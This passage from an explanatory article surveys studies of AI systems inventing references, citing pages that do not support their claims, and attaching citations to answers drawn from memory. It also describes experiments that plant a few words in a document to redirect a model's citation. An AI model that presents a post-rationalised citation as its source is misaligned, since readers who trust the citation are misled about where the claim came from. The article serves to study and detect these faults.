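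Open web search leaves more room for error. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems, most from 2025 or earlier, attached to their answers. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 3.0 to 13.3 per cent of the addresses were invented. The measure isn't exact, because a real page that vanished before anyone archived it would also count as invented.

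The deep research version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of only 3.5 per cent, and most of its dead links had once been real pages. Rao and colleagues suspect that it cites only pages it has visited, though they couldn't see inside either system. They then gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that had already failed.

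The newest rates come from *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions on Thai legislation from November, which checked every section cited by 33 models against the statute book. When answering from memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2 per cent of their citations. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of theirs. Several small open models rarely or never used the tool, and some of them invented around a fifth of the sections they cited.

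That same month Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, led its *Weekend reads* (2026) with the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The Thai results make this plausible for the best current models, at least when they search. But a statute book is short and complete, so a system can check its citations against every law, while no index of science is complete. People also still use older and smaller models, sometimes with search switched off.

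### Fabricated references in print

The references that earlier models invented are still in the literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated their number by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1 per cent. They then removed references to non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54 per cent unmatched. They looked for these in Google Scholar.

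Some references had always failed to match, because of formatting faults or gaps in the indexes, and the share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that share as the normal level of error and counted only the excess above it as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. If the trend held until December, the four collections took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

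This method accounts well for real works missing from every index, since such works also existed before chatbots. It can't identify which references are fabricated, and it would give a misleading result if anything else made references harder to match after 2022. But the pattern points to AI. On arXiv, the excess was larger in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, and in the individual papers that showed those signs.

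Editors and reviewers remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained. They also estimate that 78.8 per cent of fabricated references in arXiv submissions get past the moderators.

Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. Some papers contain many more, and Topaz and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Spot checks are unreliable when only a few references are fabricated. If one reference in a list of 50 is fabricated, someone who checks five at random has a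 one in ten chance of finding it.

An audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 covered about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. It looked up the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or PubMed number. A reference counted as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and the title was in none of the major databases. After automated and manual screening, 4,046 references in 2,810 papers remained. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the audit's design alongside that of Zhao and colleagues.

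Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that fabricated references appeared in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, when the other study also found its steepest rise. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that not all the references were AI-generated, but that AI was very likely associated with them by now. Badalova and Mayr note that companies that sell fake papers could also be responsible for some.

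The two studies differ on the scale of fabrication. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference had risen by 2 percentage points or more in every collection, which is about nine times the Lancet audit's rate for 2025. The main reason is probably that the Lancet audit excluded 28 million references without an identifier, which invented papers often lack. The audit's count is best read as a minimum because it includes only confirmed cases, while Zhao and colleagues' higher estimate depends on the assumption that ordinary errors stayed at their old level.

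### Detection tools and the meaning of a flag

Several free programs now run the whole check automatically. In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic. The problems included wrong DOIs and mismatched authors as well as works they could not find.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
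|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools missed almost no problematic references, but they flagged about half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problematic references. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Commercial software isn't reliable either. Shi and colleagues ran GPTZero's checker on 467 faulty references from real manuscripts, and it missed 129.

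A general chatbot may detect fabricated citations as well as a specialized tool. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, planted ten non-existent works and ten references with corrupted details among 100 references from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent works. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Ali and Elawady don't report how many genuine references the two systems flagged, so a teacher can't tell how seriously to take a flag. They advise having a person review flagged references instead of rejecting them automatically.

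How likely a flagged reference is to be fabricated also depends on how common fabrication is in the list. A hypothetical check that caught every fabricated reference and wrongly flagged only 1.5 per cent of real ones would be better than any in the table. That error rate is about the share that Zhao and colleagues could not match before they turned to Google Scholar. The check could be run on two sets of 10,000 references, one with 35 per cent fabricated, as with the 2026 models working from memory, and the other with 0.27 per cent, as in PubMed Central.

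| | 35% fabricated | 0.27% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references, all flagged | 3,500 | 27 |
| Real references | 6,500 | 9,973 |
| Real references wrongly flagged | 98 | 150 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97% | 15% |

In general, if a fraction f of the references is fabricated, the share of flags that are right is

f / (f + 0.015 × (1 − f)).

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has so few fabrications that false alarms outnumber them by more than five to one. The ratio would be much worse with RefChecker's error rates. If it flagged half of all sound references in PubMed Central, only about one in 200 flagged references would be fabricated.

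Real audits have had the same problem. İlter's improved program marked 49 references as likely fabrications, but only 5 of them were, and it missed the other 8 fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and could confirm 30 (6 per cent) as fabricated. The confirmed cases still showed a trend, rising at the field's main conference from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

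The person with the painful knee should therefore consider where her reference came from. If an older model produced it from memory and she can't find the article, the model probably made it up. If she can't find a reference from a published review, a typing error or a gap in the index is more likely, and she should search further before accusing anyone of making it up.

### How an invented work gets into an index

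The clerk who indexed the four knee papers never checked whether a cited paper existed, even though the index has so far served as the standard for judging references. Suppose an AI system invents a fifth paper, E, and the author of a new review cites it. The clerk files a card under E, which then has an entry and one citation, although nobody wrote it. The next author who wants to verify E finds the entry and cites it too.

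Google Scholar contains entries for works that it has found only in other papers' references. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references to nonexistent publications already have such an entry. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections.

Their method shows why checking references is difficult. They accepted a work as real if Google Scholar had a clear record of it, or if several papers consistently cited the same title. The second rule avoids rejecting real works that were never put online, such as old books or local reports. But it would also accept a fabricated work once enough authors had copied the citation, so their count will miss more fabricated works as these citations spread.

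A fabricated title can spread from one reference list to the next, as the misprints in citations of Kosterlitz and Thouless did. AI models don't yet seem to copy fabrications much. When Topaz and colleagues gave them the 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, the models rarely reproduced it. The titles they gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the original fabrication, on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost none of the identifiers matched. That could change if developers train new models on papers that contain the fabrications. Several models might then cite the same nonexistent work, which would make agreement between models a weaker test of whether a source exists.

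The solution is to look for the work itself and give no weight to an entry that is based only on other people's references. A Crossref record is better evidence because it normally means that a publisher registered the work. The full text is better still, and the person with the painful knee needs it anyway to check whether the trial reported six months of relief.

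## Does the cited source support the statement, and did the AI system use it?

Once the person with the painful knee has the full text of the article, she can check whether it supports the AI system's statement. Finding out whether the system used the article requires an experiment.

Search prevents most invented sources, but search programs often choose pages by similarity of topic, and a page on the right topic may not support the sentence that cites it. *ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, succeeded in language processing. A well-known paper that applies the Transformer to images uses many of the same words as the claim but doesn't support it.

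### Checking an answer claim by claim

The checker starts by splitting the answer into single claims, since one sentence can combine a supported claim with an unsupported one. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies this method to medical answers. Each claim must make sense on its own, so "it lasts six months" becomes "the pain relief from the injection lasts six months".

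The checker then fetches the cited text, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim. The passage may support the claim, contradict it, or contain too little information to decide. The checker also needs to read enough of the surrounding text, because a sentence about six months of relief might describe an earlier trial that the article goes on to criticise.

Two measures summarise the verdicts. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. Suppose the AI system's answer makes five statements and cites three of the imaginary papers on the injection.

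| Statement | Cites | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| In a small trial, the injection eased knee pain for six months. | A, B | A does. B recommends the injection but doesn't mention how long relief lasts. |
| An overview of knee treatments recommends the injection. | B | Yes |
| A larger trial confirmed the benefit. | C | No, C found no relief. |
| The injection is safe for people with diabetes. | none | No source |
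| Relief begins within a week. | none | No source |

Two of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 50 per cent. Two of the five statements have full support, so recall is 40 per cent. If the system dropped the citation to C and kept the false statement, precision would rise to 67 per cent and recall would not change. A system can therefore score well on precision by citing rarely.

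Researchers also differ widely in how strictly they apply the definitions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, measures precision with a prompt under which a citation passes if the source supports some key points of the statement and fails if the two are almost unrelated. All four citations in the table could pass that test, even the one to C, which describes a larger trial. Neither measure covers source quality. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats that as a separate question about study design, date and the patients studied.

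### What audits of AI systems have found

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that audits medical answers. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical reference text, and the system being tested answers it and lists web addresses as sources. The program splits the answer into statements, downloads the sources, and has GPT-4 judge whether each statement is supported by at least one of them. A statement therefore counts as supported even if the source that supports it is cited elsewhere in the answer.

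The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 with web search did not invent URLs, but that nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The share of individual statements that lacked support could be much smaller. If an answer has ten statements and each independently has a 93 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 per cent.

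GPT-4 is now several generations old. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026) tested 14 more recent models in May 2026 on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. A program paired every sentence with its source and downloaded the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

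For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent of the pages were on topic. But the share of cases in which the pages supported the stated facts ranged from only 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 48 per cent. Someone who skims a cited page will usually find the right subject, which makes an unsupported detail easy to miss.

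Support also fell as the systems searched more. With a limit of two searches or other tool calls, the cited sources supported 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's cited facts, compared with 17 per cent with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80 to 58 per cent. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

The scoring rule may also contribute. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences. A sentence can therefore count as a failure even if the citation was only for a later sentence, and a longer report can contain more such sentences.

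Rao and colleagues summarise two other audits, which produced quite different figures. In DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. In DRACO, a 2026 test based on questions from users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. Some of the questions in Onweller and colleagues' test came from DeepResearch Bench, so differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap between 94 and 77 per cent. The figures are more useful for comparing systems within one audit than across audits. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

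### Where the support gets lost

A deep-research system rewrites its findings several times. One component searches the web and summarises pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and a main component assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through the three systems that led a ranking of open-source research tools in May 2026. On 20 tasks, citation recall was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit.

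Components that condensed one page at a time had error rates between 0.9 and 14.9 per cent. In AI-Q, the component that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62.0 per cent of its sentences. This fits the suspicion that models have trouble keeping many sources apart.

Low recall had different causes in the three systems. In AI-Q, about 31 per cent of the errors in the final report were fabrications, and most of the rest were citation faults, such as a sentence that matched the notes but had lost its source. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers cannot open. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 95 per cent of the errors were fabrications, and the system often attached precise, made-up statistics to real sources. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so a reader could not have spotted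 the problem from the writing.

Some of the citation faults may be easy to fix. Hirsch and colleagues added one sentence to AI-Q's instructions, telling the main component not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent and precision from 87.6 to 91.0 per cent. The recall figures have a standard error of about four points, so the gain in recall could be due to chance.

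### How reliable are the automated judges?

In all the audits described here in detail, a language model decides whether the source supports the claim, and its mistakes affect the results. According to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time. Suppose that a judge is wrong about 12 per cent of the supported claims and 12 per cent of the unsupported ones. If the true share of supported claims is s, the measured share is

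0.88s + 0.12(1 − s) = 0.12 + 0.76s.

These errors pull every score towards 50 per cent, so bad systems score too high and good ones too low. If the judge used by Onweller and colleagues were this accurate, their range of 39 to 77 per cent would correspond to a true range of 35 to 85 per cent. The best model would then be close to human authors in medical journals, who quote their sources without any error about 83 per cent of the time. The judge's mistakes could not explain the worst scores, because correcting for them would make those scores lower.

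However, the error rate of that judge is unknown. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but don't report how often they agreed with it. Hirsch and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 50 sentences, and the verdicts matched in 76 per cent. Their test was harder because it had six possible labels instead of two. The annotators didn't always agree with one another, and their kappa of 0.71 is close to the average for people who check medical quotations.

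Another way to test a judge is to give it claims for which people have already decided the correct verdict. In *Zero-shot Scientific Claim Verification Using LLMs and Citation Text*, Alvarez, Bennett and Wang (2024) built such a set, called SCitance, from real citing sentences, in which authors report what another paper found. It builds on an older collection, SciFact, for which experts rewrote citing sentences as short claims and annotators compared those claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. SCitance uses the original sentences, which are longer and more complex.

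This gave them 251 sentences that the abstract supported and 180 for which it contained too little information. They had no contradictions, so they asked GPT-3.5 to negate sentences with as few changes as possible. A sentence stating that about 90 per cent of sudden infant deaths occur before the age of six months became one that put the figure at 10 per cent. With 225 of these, SCitance has 656 pairs of sentence and abstract, of which 91 are for testing. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 80.1 per cent of the test pairs. (The usual measure for such tests, micro-F1, is the same as the share of right verdicts when each pair has one label.)

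The artificial contradictions are a weakness. When Alvarez and colleagues withheld the abstracts, GPT-4 still distinguished genuine sentences from negated ones 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always choosing the more common label. They took this as a sign that the negations were fairly hard to spot from the sentence alone. But it also means that a model can answer some of the questions from general knowledge, so a high score doesn't prove that the judge compared the sentence with the source.

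Building a larger set of this kind will require discarding many citing sentences. For *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) had experts classify 50 excerpts from each of four existing collections. In 28.5 per cent of the excerpts, the author did not use the cited paper as evidence for a statement. A typical example is a sentence that only names the paper from which the author took some settings.

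### Abstract first, full text when unsure

An abstract often leaves out the detail that a claim depends on, but the full paper is harder to obtain and contains much that is irrelevant. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that reads the abstract first. If GPT-5.4 finds that the abstract supports or contradicts the claim, the system stops. Otherwise it looks for the full text, cuts it into long passages, selects up to two that are closest in meaning to the claim, and has GPT-4 decide.

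On the SCitance test pairs, DeepSciVerify reached a micro-F1 of 86.7 and settled 67 per cent of cases without the full text. GPT-4 scored 82.2 with abstracts alone and 81.3 when it handled both stages, so the gain seems to come from combining two models with different tendencies.

GPT-5.4 classed a third of the supported claims as undecided. That would be a serious fault in a final verdict, but here those claims only go on to the next stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error and classed 34 per cent of the undecided claims as supported. This error is worse for someone with a painful knee, because she would think the article supports the injection when it doesn't settle the matter.

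The improvement from 82.2 to 86.7 amounts to about four of the 91 test pairs, so it may not hold up on a larger set. The annotators based their labels on the abstracts, so if the full text supports a claim that the abstract leaves open, DeepSciVerify is marked wrong for saying so. The full text may also be unavailable. The system found it for 81 per cent of the 412 papers in SCitance, and found an abstract for 95 per cent.

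### Answers from memory with a source attached

A language model can answer many questions from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and receives two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's night life. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation, it may well cite the same document, and the reader sees the same text. The model could also match carelessly and cite the night-life document only because it contains the word "Berlin".

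A system that writes its answer first and adds sources afterwards does not, by design, use those sources to write the answer. If a system cites as it writes, researchers have to change the sources and run it again to find out whether it used them. They could remove paper A, but an unchanged answer would prove little, because the system could still get the six months from another paper that repeats A's result.

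Altering the source is more informative. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A false number in the new answer must have come from the passages, while they counted the original number as coming from the AI system's memory. In the knee example, this would mean changing "six months" to "nine months" in every source and checking whether the answer still gave six.

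The researchers gave each of six open models 800 questions. Among the claims they could classify, the share that came from the model's memory ranged from 1.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89 and 100 per cent of these remembered claims, about as often as to their other claims, so a citation did not indicate that a claim came from a source.

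The result depends on how far the false date is from the true one.

| Change in the date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may accept a slightly wrong date but reject an absurd one, so the top row is probably the best guide to ordinary use, where sources rarely place an event in the wrong century. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the date in the passage and the one from its training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. They are arguably the most useful answers for a reader because they show that the date needs checking.

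Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the altered passages, even on the 220 questions it could answer without any passages. It ignored them in 13.2 per cent of those cases, compared with 2.9 per cent of the rest. Larger models can answer more questions from memory, which may be why the larger Qwen models ignored altered passages more often.

Abbas and colleagues found that standard programs for judging whether a source supports a claim did no better than chance at catching claims a model had made from memory. They argue that no such check can work, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't test it. They had removed the true date from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the remembered claims, and a competent checker should have noticed. The programs' failure mainly shows that they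 are poor at comparing dates.

### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to cite sources in its answers. They copied a few words of the model's answer into a document that it had classed as relevant but had not cited, and then asked the question again. The model now cited that document in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent when they put the words in a random document.

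Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still available.

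The model cited the document containing the planted words for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3 per cent on a set of web pages. There were no such citations in the control, so the planted words caused them. The control also showed that counting citations alone is misleading in another version of the test, where the words are planted in a document that the model already cites for a different statement. The model cited that document 79 to 90 per cent of the time with the planted words, and 100 per cent of the time without them.

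Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one of the four sets. This is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the citations.

It is less clear that the planting test detects answers from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then chosen a citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered cartoon summary contains the answer's wording, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. The test shows that small changes in wording can change which passage a model cites. Altering the facts is a better way to find out where an answer came from.

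Nobody yet knows how common the problem is in current commercial systems, because both recent experiments used small open models. A developer could run the alteration test on its own products, but an outsider would have to supply the pages, since nobody can edit the live web for a test.

### Does faithfulness matter to someone who can check the source?

If the person with the painful knee is going to read the article anyway, she has little reason to care how the AI system found it, because that doesn't affect whether the trial reported six months of relief. Researchers, too, sometimes remember a finding and then look for a paper to cite, and nobody would call a sound reference useless for that reason. On this view, an evaluator should check only whether the cited source supports the statement.

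One argument for the opposing view is that some readers can't easily judge whether a source supports a statement. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex and simply comparing sentences may not be enough. A patient who can't follow the statistics in a trial may trust an answer because she believes the system based it on the trial. If it didn't, her trust is misplaced. Hospitals that supply their own guidelines to an AI system also have reason to care whether it uses them, because after they correct a guideline, the system may still give the old answer from memory and cite the corrected document.

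Abbas and colleagues go further and argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim that it did not produce. That is too strong, because whether the patients in the trial felt better does not depend on what the system remembered. But a post-rationalised citation does lose most of its value to a reader who never opens it. Suppose that a system starts from a remembered claim and can find a supporting paper for 95 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones. A citation would then raise a claim's chance of being true from 50 to only 54 per cent. Suppose instead that the system reads the literature first, and that it would state and cite 95 per cent of the true claims but only 20 per cent of the false ones. The citation would then raise the chance from 50 to 83 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether the search could have changed the answer.

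A system can cite its sources faithfully and still omit contrary evidence. If it retrieves only paper A, relies on it and cites it, the citation is faithful, but the person with the painful knee doesn't learn about the larger trial that found no relief. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and point out contradictions. An answer that met this standard would cite paper C as well as paper A.

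## Can links made by other authors corroborate an AI system's citation?

The links in paper A's index entry lead the person with the painful knee to paper C. Such links may also help her judge the AI system's citation of paper A. She can read what later authors write about A, check whether A is linked to other papers on her question, or follow A's references back to older work.

Anyone using other authors' links to check an AI system's citation needs a real citation index, because a language model can't be trusted to supply the links from memory. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which papers cite each of 50 publications. The model returned 53 records, and none matched any of the 638 in the Dimensions index.

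### What later authors write about the source

The checker opens the papers in A's index entry, copies the sentences that refer to A, and sets each beside the AI system's statement. Suppose the statement is that the injection relieves knee pain for six months, and the imaginary papers contain these sentences:

| Paper | Citing sentence | Did A report six months of relief? | Does the injection work? |
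|---|---|---|---|
| B | The injection is a good option for knee pain (A). | Silent | Yes |
| C | Patients in an early trial reported six months of relief (A), but ours reported none. | Yes | No |
| D | Trials of the injection have given conflicting results (A, C). | Silent | Undecided |

Paper C disputes the treatment, but it's the only paper that confirms what Paper A reported. A critic can be a good source on what a paper reported, because critics have little reason to exaggerate a result they are about to contradict.

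If other authors attribute the same finding to the cited paper, the AI system has probably not misread it. But they may all be wrong. For example, systematic reviews have cited a commentary that argues against the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale as support for it. An AI system that made the same mistake would find that almost all the other citing authors agreed with it, but anyone who opened the commentary would see the error. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the citing authors copied from one another.

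If other authors write that relief in A's trial lasted three months, somebody has misread A, and the reader should open it to find out who. If they accept that relief lasted six months but doubt that the injection caused it, they are disagreeing about the treatment, and the citation is still sound.

Open criticism is rare, at least in the one field where researchers have recently counted it. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, took 127 papers on software that labels objects in three-dimensional scans. A language model read every paragraph in which one of these papers discussed another work, wrote down what the paragraph claimed about that work, and labelled the claim. Of the 8,260 claims, 4,206 were neutral, 2,489 used the cited work as a benchmark for comparison, 1,474 adopted something from it, and only 723 criticised it. (A claim could have more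 than one label, unless it was neutral.)

The median paper received eight claims. If critical claims were distributed among papers at random, a paper with eight claims would still have a 48 per cent chance of receiving none. The labels seem good enough for this purpose, since Ding labelled 150 passages by hand and agreed closely with the model on which were critical (kappa = 0.90). However, the model gave an evaluative label to 11 of the 50 passages that Ding considered neutral, so the real share of neutral claims is probably higher.

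Ding and colleagues also use the claims to produce a report on how other authors received a paper. A program collects every non-neutral claim about the paper, sorts the claims by label, and has a language model describe the paper's strengths, limitations, use as a baseline and overall reception. For paper A, the report would put C's failed replication next to B's recommendation, which is what the person with the painful knee needs. It would not include the number of authors who mentioned A without expressing a view, because the program discards those claims first.

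### What silence shows

Often no citing sentence mentions the point at issue. How much this matters depends on whether citing authors would normally mention it. Research that uses citing sentences to find a paper's main claims offers some evidence on this. *Echoes of Citations* (Tan, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) treats these sentences as a free substitute for human labels, since they record what other scientists thought worth repeating.

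The researchers collected 1,224 computer science papers with at least 20 citations each, and found an average of 29 citing sentences per paper. Many of these sentences were useless, such as one with only the information that a table lists the cited work among earlier methods. The researchers kept the sentences in which citing authors called something better, proposed something new, or described a finding or a cause. They then trained a language model on claims in the cited papers that closely matched these sentences, and used it to extract the main claims from the full text of other papers.

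The extracted claims covered 79 per cent of the citing sentences that remained after filtering, and 63 per cent of the extracted claims matched at least one citing sentence. Tan and colleagues treat the second figure as the precision of their method, but an unmatched claim isn't necessarily an extraction error, because the paper may well make the claim without anybody repeating it. Of the 100 unmatched claims they examined, 60 involved a new model name that was hard to match without context, 30 were specific numerical comparisons, and 10 were background that experts take for granted. Citing authors therefore tend to leave out numbers such as "six months".

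If citing authors do not attribute a claim to a source, their silence is a reason to be suspicious when the claim is the main result of a famous paper, but almost no evidence when it is a detail. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the source makes the claim, and that if it does not, citing authors would wrongly attribute the claim to it 5 per cent of the time. If they would repeat a genuine main claim 63 per cent of the time, their silence lowers the chance from 50 to 28 per cent. If they would repeat a genuine detail only 10 per cent of the time, their silence lowers it to 49 per cent. These results are rough, because the 5 and 10 per cent are invented and the 63 per cent comes from well-cited papers in one field.

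### When the source is behind a paywall

Citing sentences are most valuable when the reader can't open the source. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, propose an "Evidence Committee" for this situation. Their program gathers later papers that are free to read and extracts what each attributes to the paywalled source. It groups similar attributions into single statements. Each statement then gets a vote v on the citation under review, which is +1 if it supports the citation, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The votes have weights γ, based on influence relative to the field, and the program adds them up:

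score = v₁γ₁ + v₂γ₂ + … + vₙγₙ.

The score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose later papers attribute three things to paper A: relief for six months (weight 0.5), relief for three months (weight 0.2), and a recommendation that mentions no duration (weight 0.3). If the AI system cites paper A for six months of relief, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.3. The program can accept the citation, reject it, or abstain if the evidence is too sparse or inconsistent.

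The option to abstain is sensible, but the weights are questionable. Influential authors aren't necessarily careful readers, and in medicine, journals with a higher impact factor have only slightly fewer quotation errors. A committee would also have misjudged the commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, however it weighted the votes. An obscure trial may have too few citing papers to form a committee. Li and colleagues' test set can't show how often this happens, because it uses the most-cited recent article from the leading journal in each of 254 fields.

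### Whether the source sits among works on the same question

A checker can also use the links without reading any text. Two papers are bibliographically coupled if they refer to the same earlier work. Two works are co-cited if a later paper refers to both. In the square table R from the four knee papers, coupling compares two rows and co-citation compares two columns:

shared references of i and j = the sum over k of R(i, k) × R(j, k)

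papers that cite both i and j = the sum over k of R(k, i) × R(k, j).

Long reference lists overlap more easily than short ones, and famous works turn up alongside almost everything. To correct for this, the checker divides each count by the square root of the product of the two totals. If one paper has 40 references, another has 50, and they share 9, their coupling is

9 / √(40 × 50) = 9 / √2000 = 0.20.

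If one work has 120 citations, another has 30, and 24 papers cite both, their co-citation score is

24 / √(120 × 30) = 24 / 60 = 0.40.

The score of 0.40 is high for this pair. At most 30 papers could have cited both works, so the maximum score is 30/60, or 0.50. If the more-cited work were a statistics manual with 10,000 citations, the same 24 papers would give a score of only 0.04.

A checker can compute coupling as soon as a paper appears, because its references are already fixed, provided the index has the reference list. Co-citation suits older papers better, since it starts at zero and changes as later authors cite the papers together. Search tools use both measures to suggest reading. For example, Connected Papers builds its map of similar papers from them, as *Idea2Prior* (2026) notes.

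An AI system's statement has no reference list of its own, so the checker has to compare the cited source with papers already known to address the question, such as those in a good review. A source with no links to those papers may be the wrong one. This check would expose errors like the one GPT-5.2 made when it gave a real identifier that belonged to an unrelated bioinformatics paper. But a source from an unexpected field may also be useful. Garfield discovered the reading aid for the blind through an article on information theory, which a program that flags unusual links would have marked as suspect.

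A high score shows that two papers deal with related matters. It does not show that they agree, as the knee papers illustrate.

| Pair | Measure | Calculation | Score | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Coupling, through A | 1 / √(1 × 2) | 0.71 | B recommends the injection, and C found no relief. |
| A and C | Co-citation, by D | 1 / √(3 × 1) | 0.58 | A's patients reported relief, and C's did not. |

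Both pairs score highly even though the papers in each pair disagree. This is normal, since a failed replication must cite the original trial and much of the same background, and any later review that compares the two will cite them together. If the AI system cited paper C for the claim that the injection works, C would still be closely linked to the other papers on the injection.

### Following the references back

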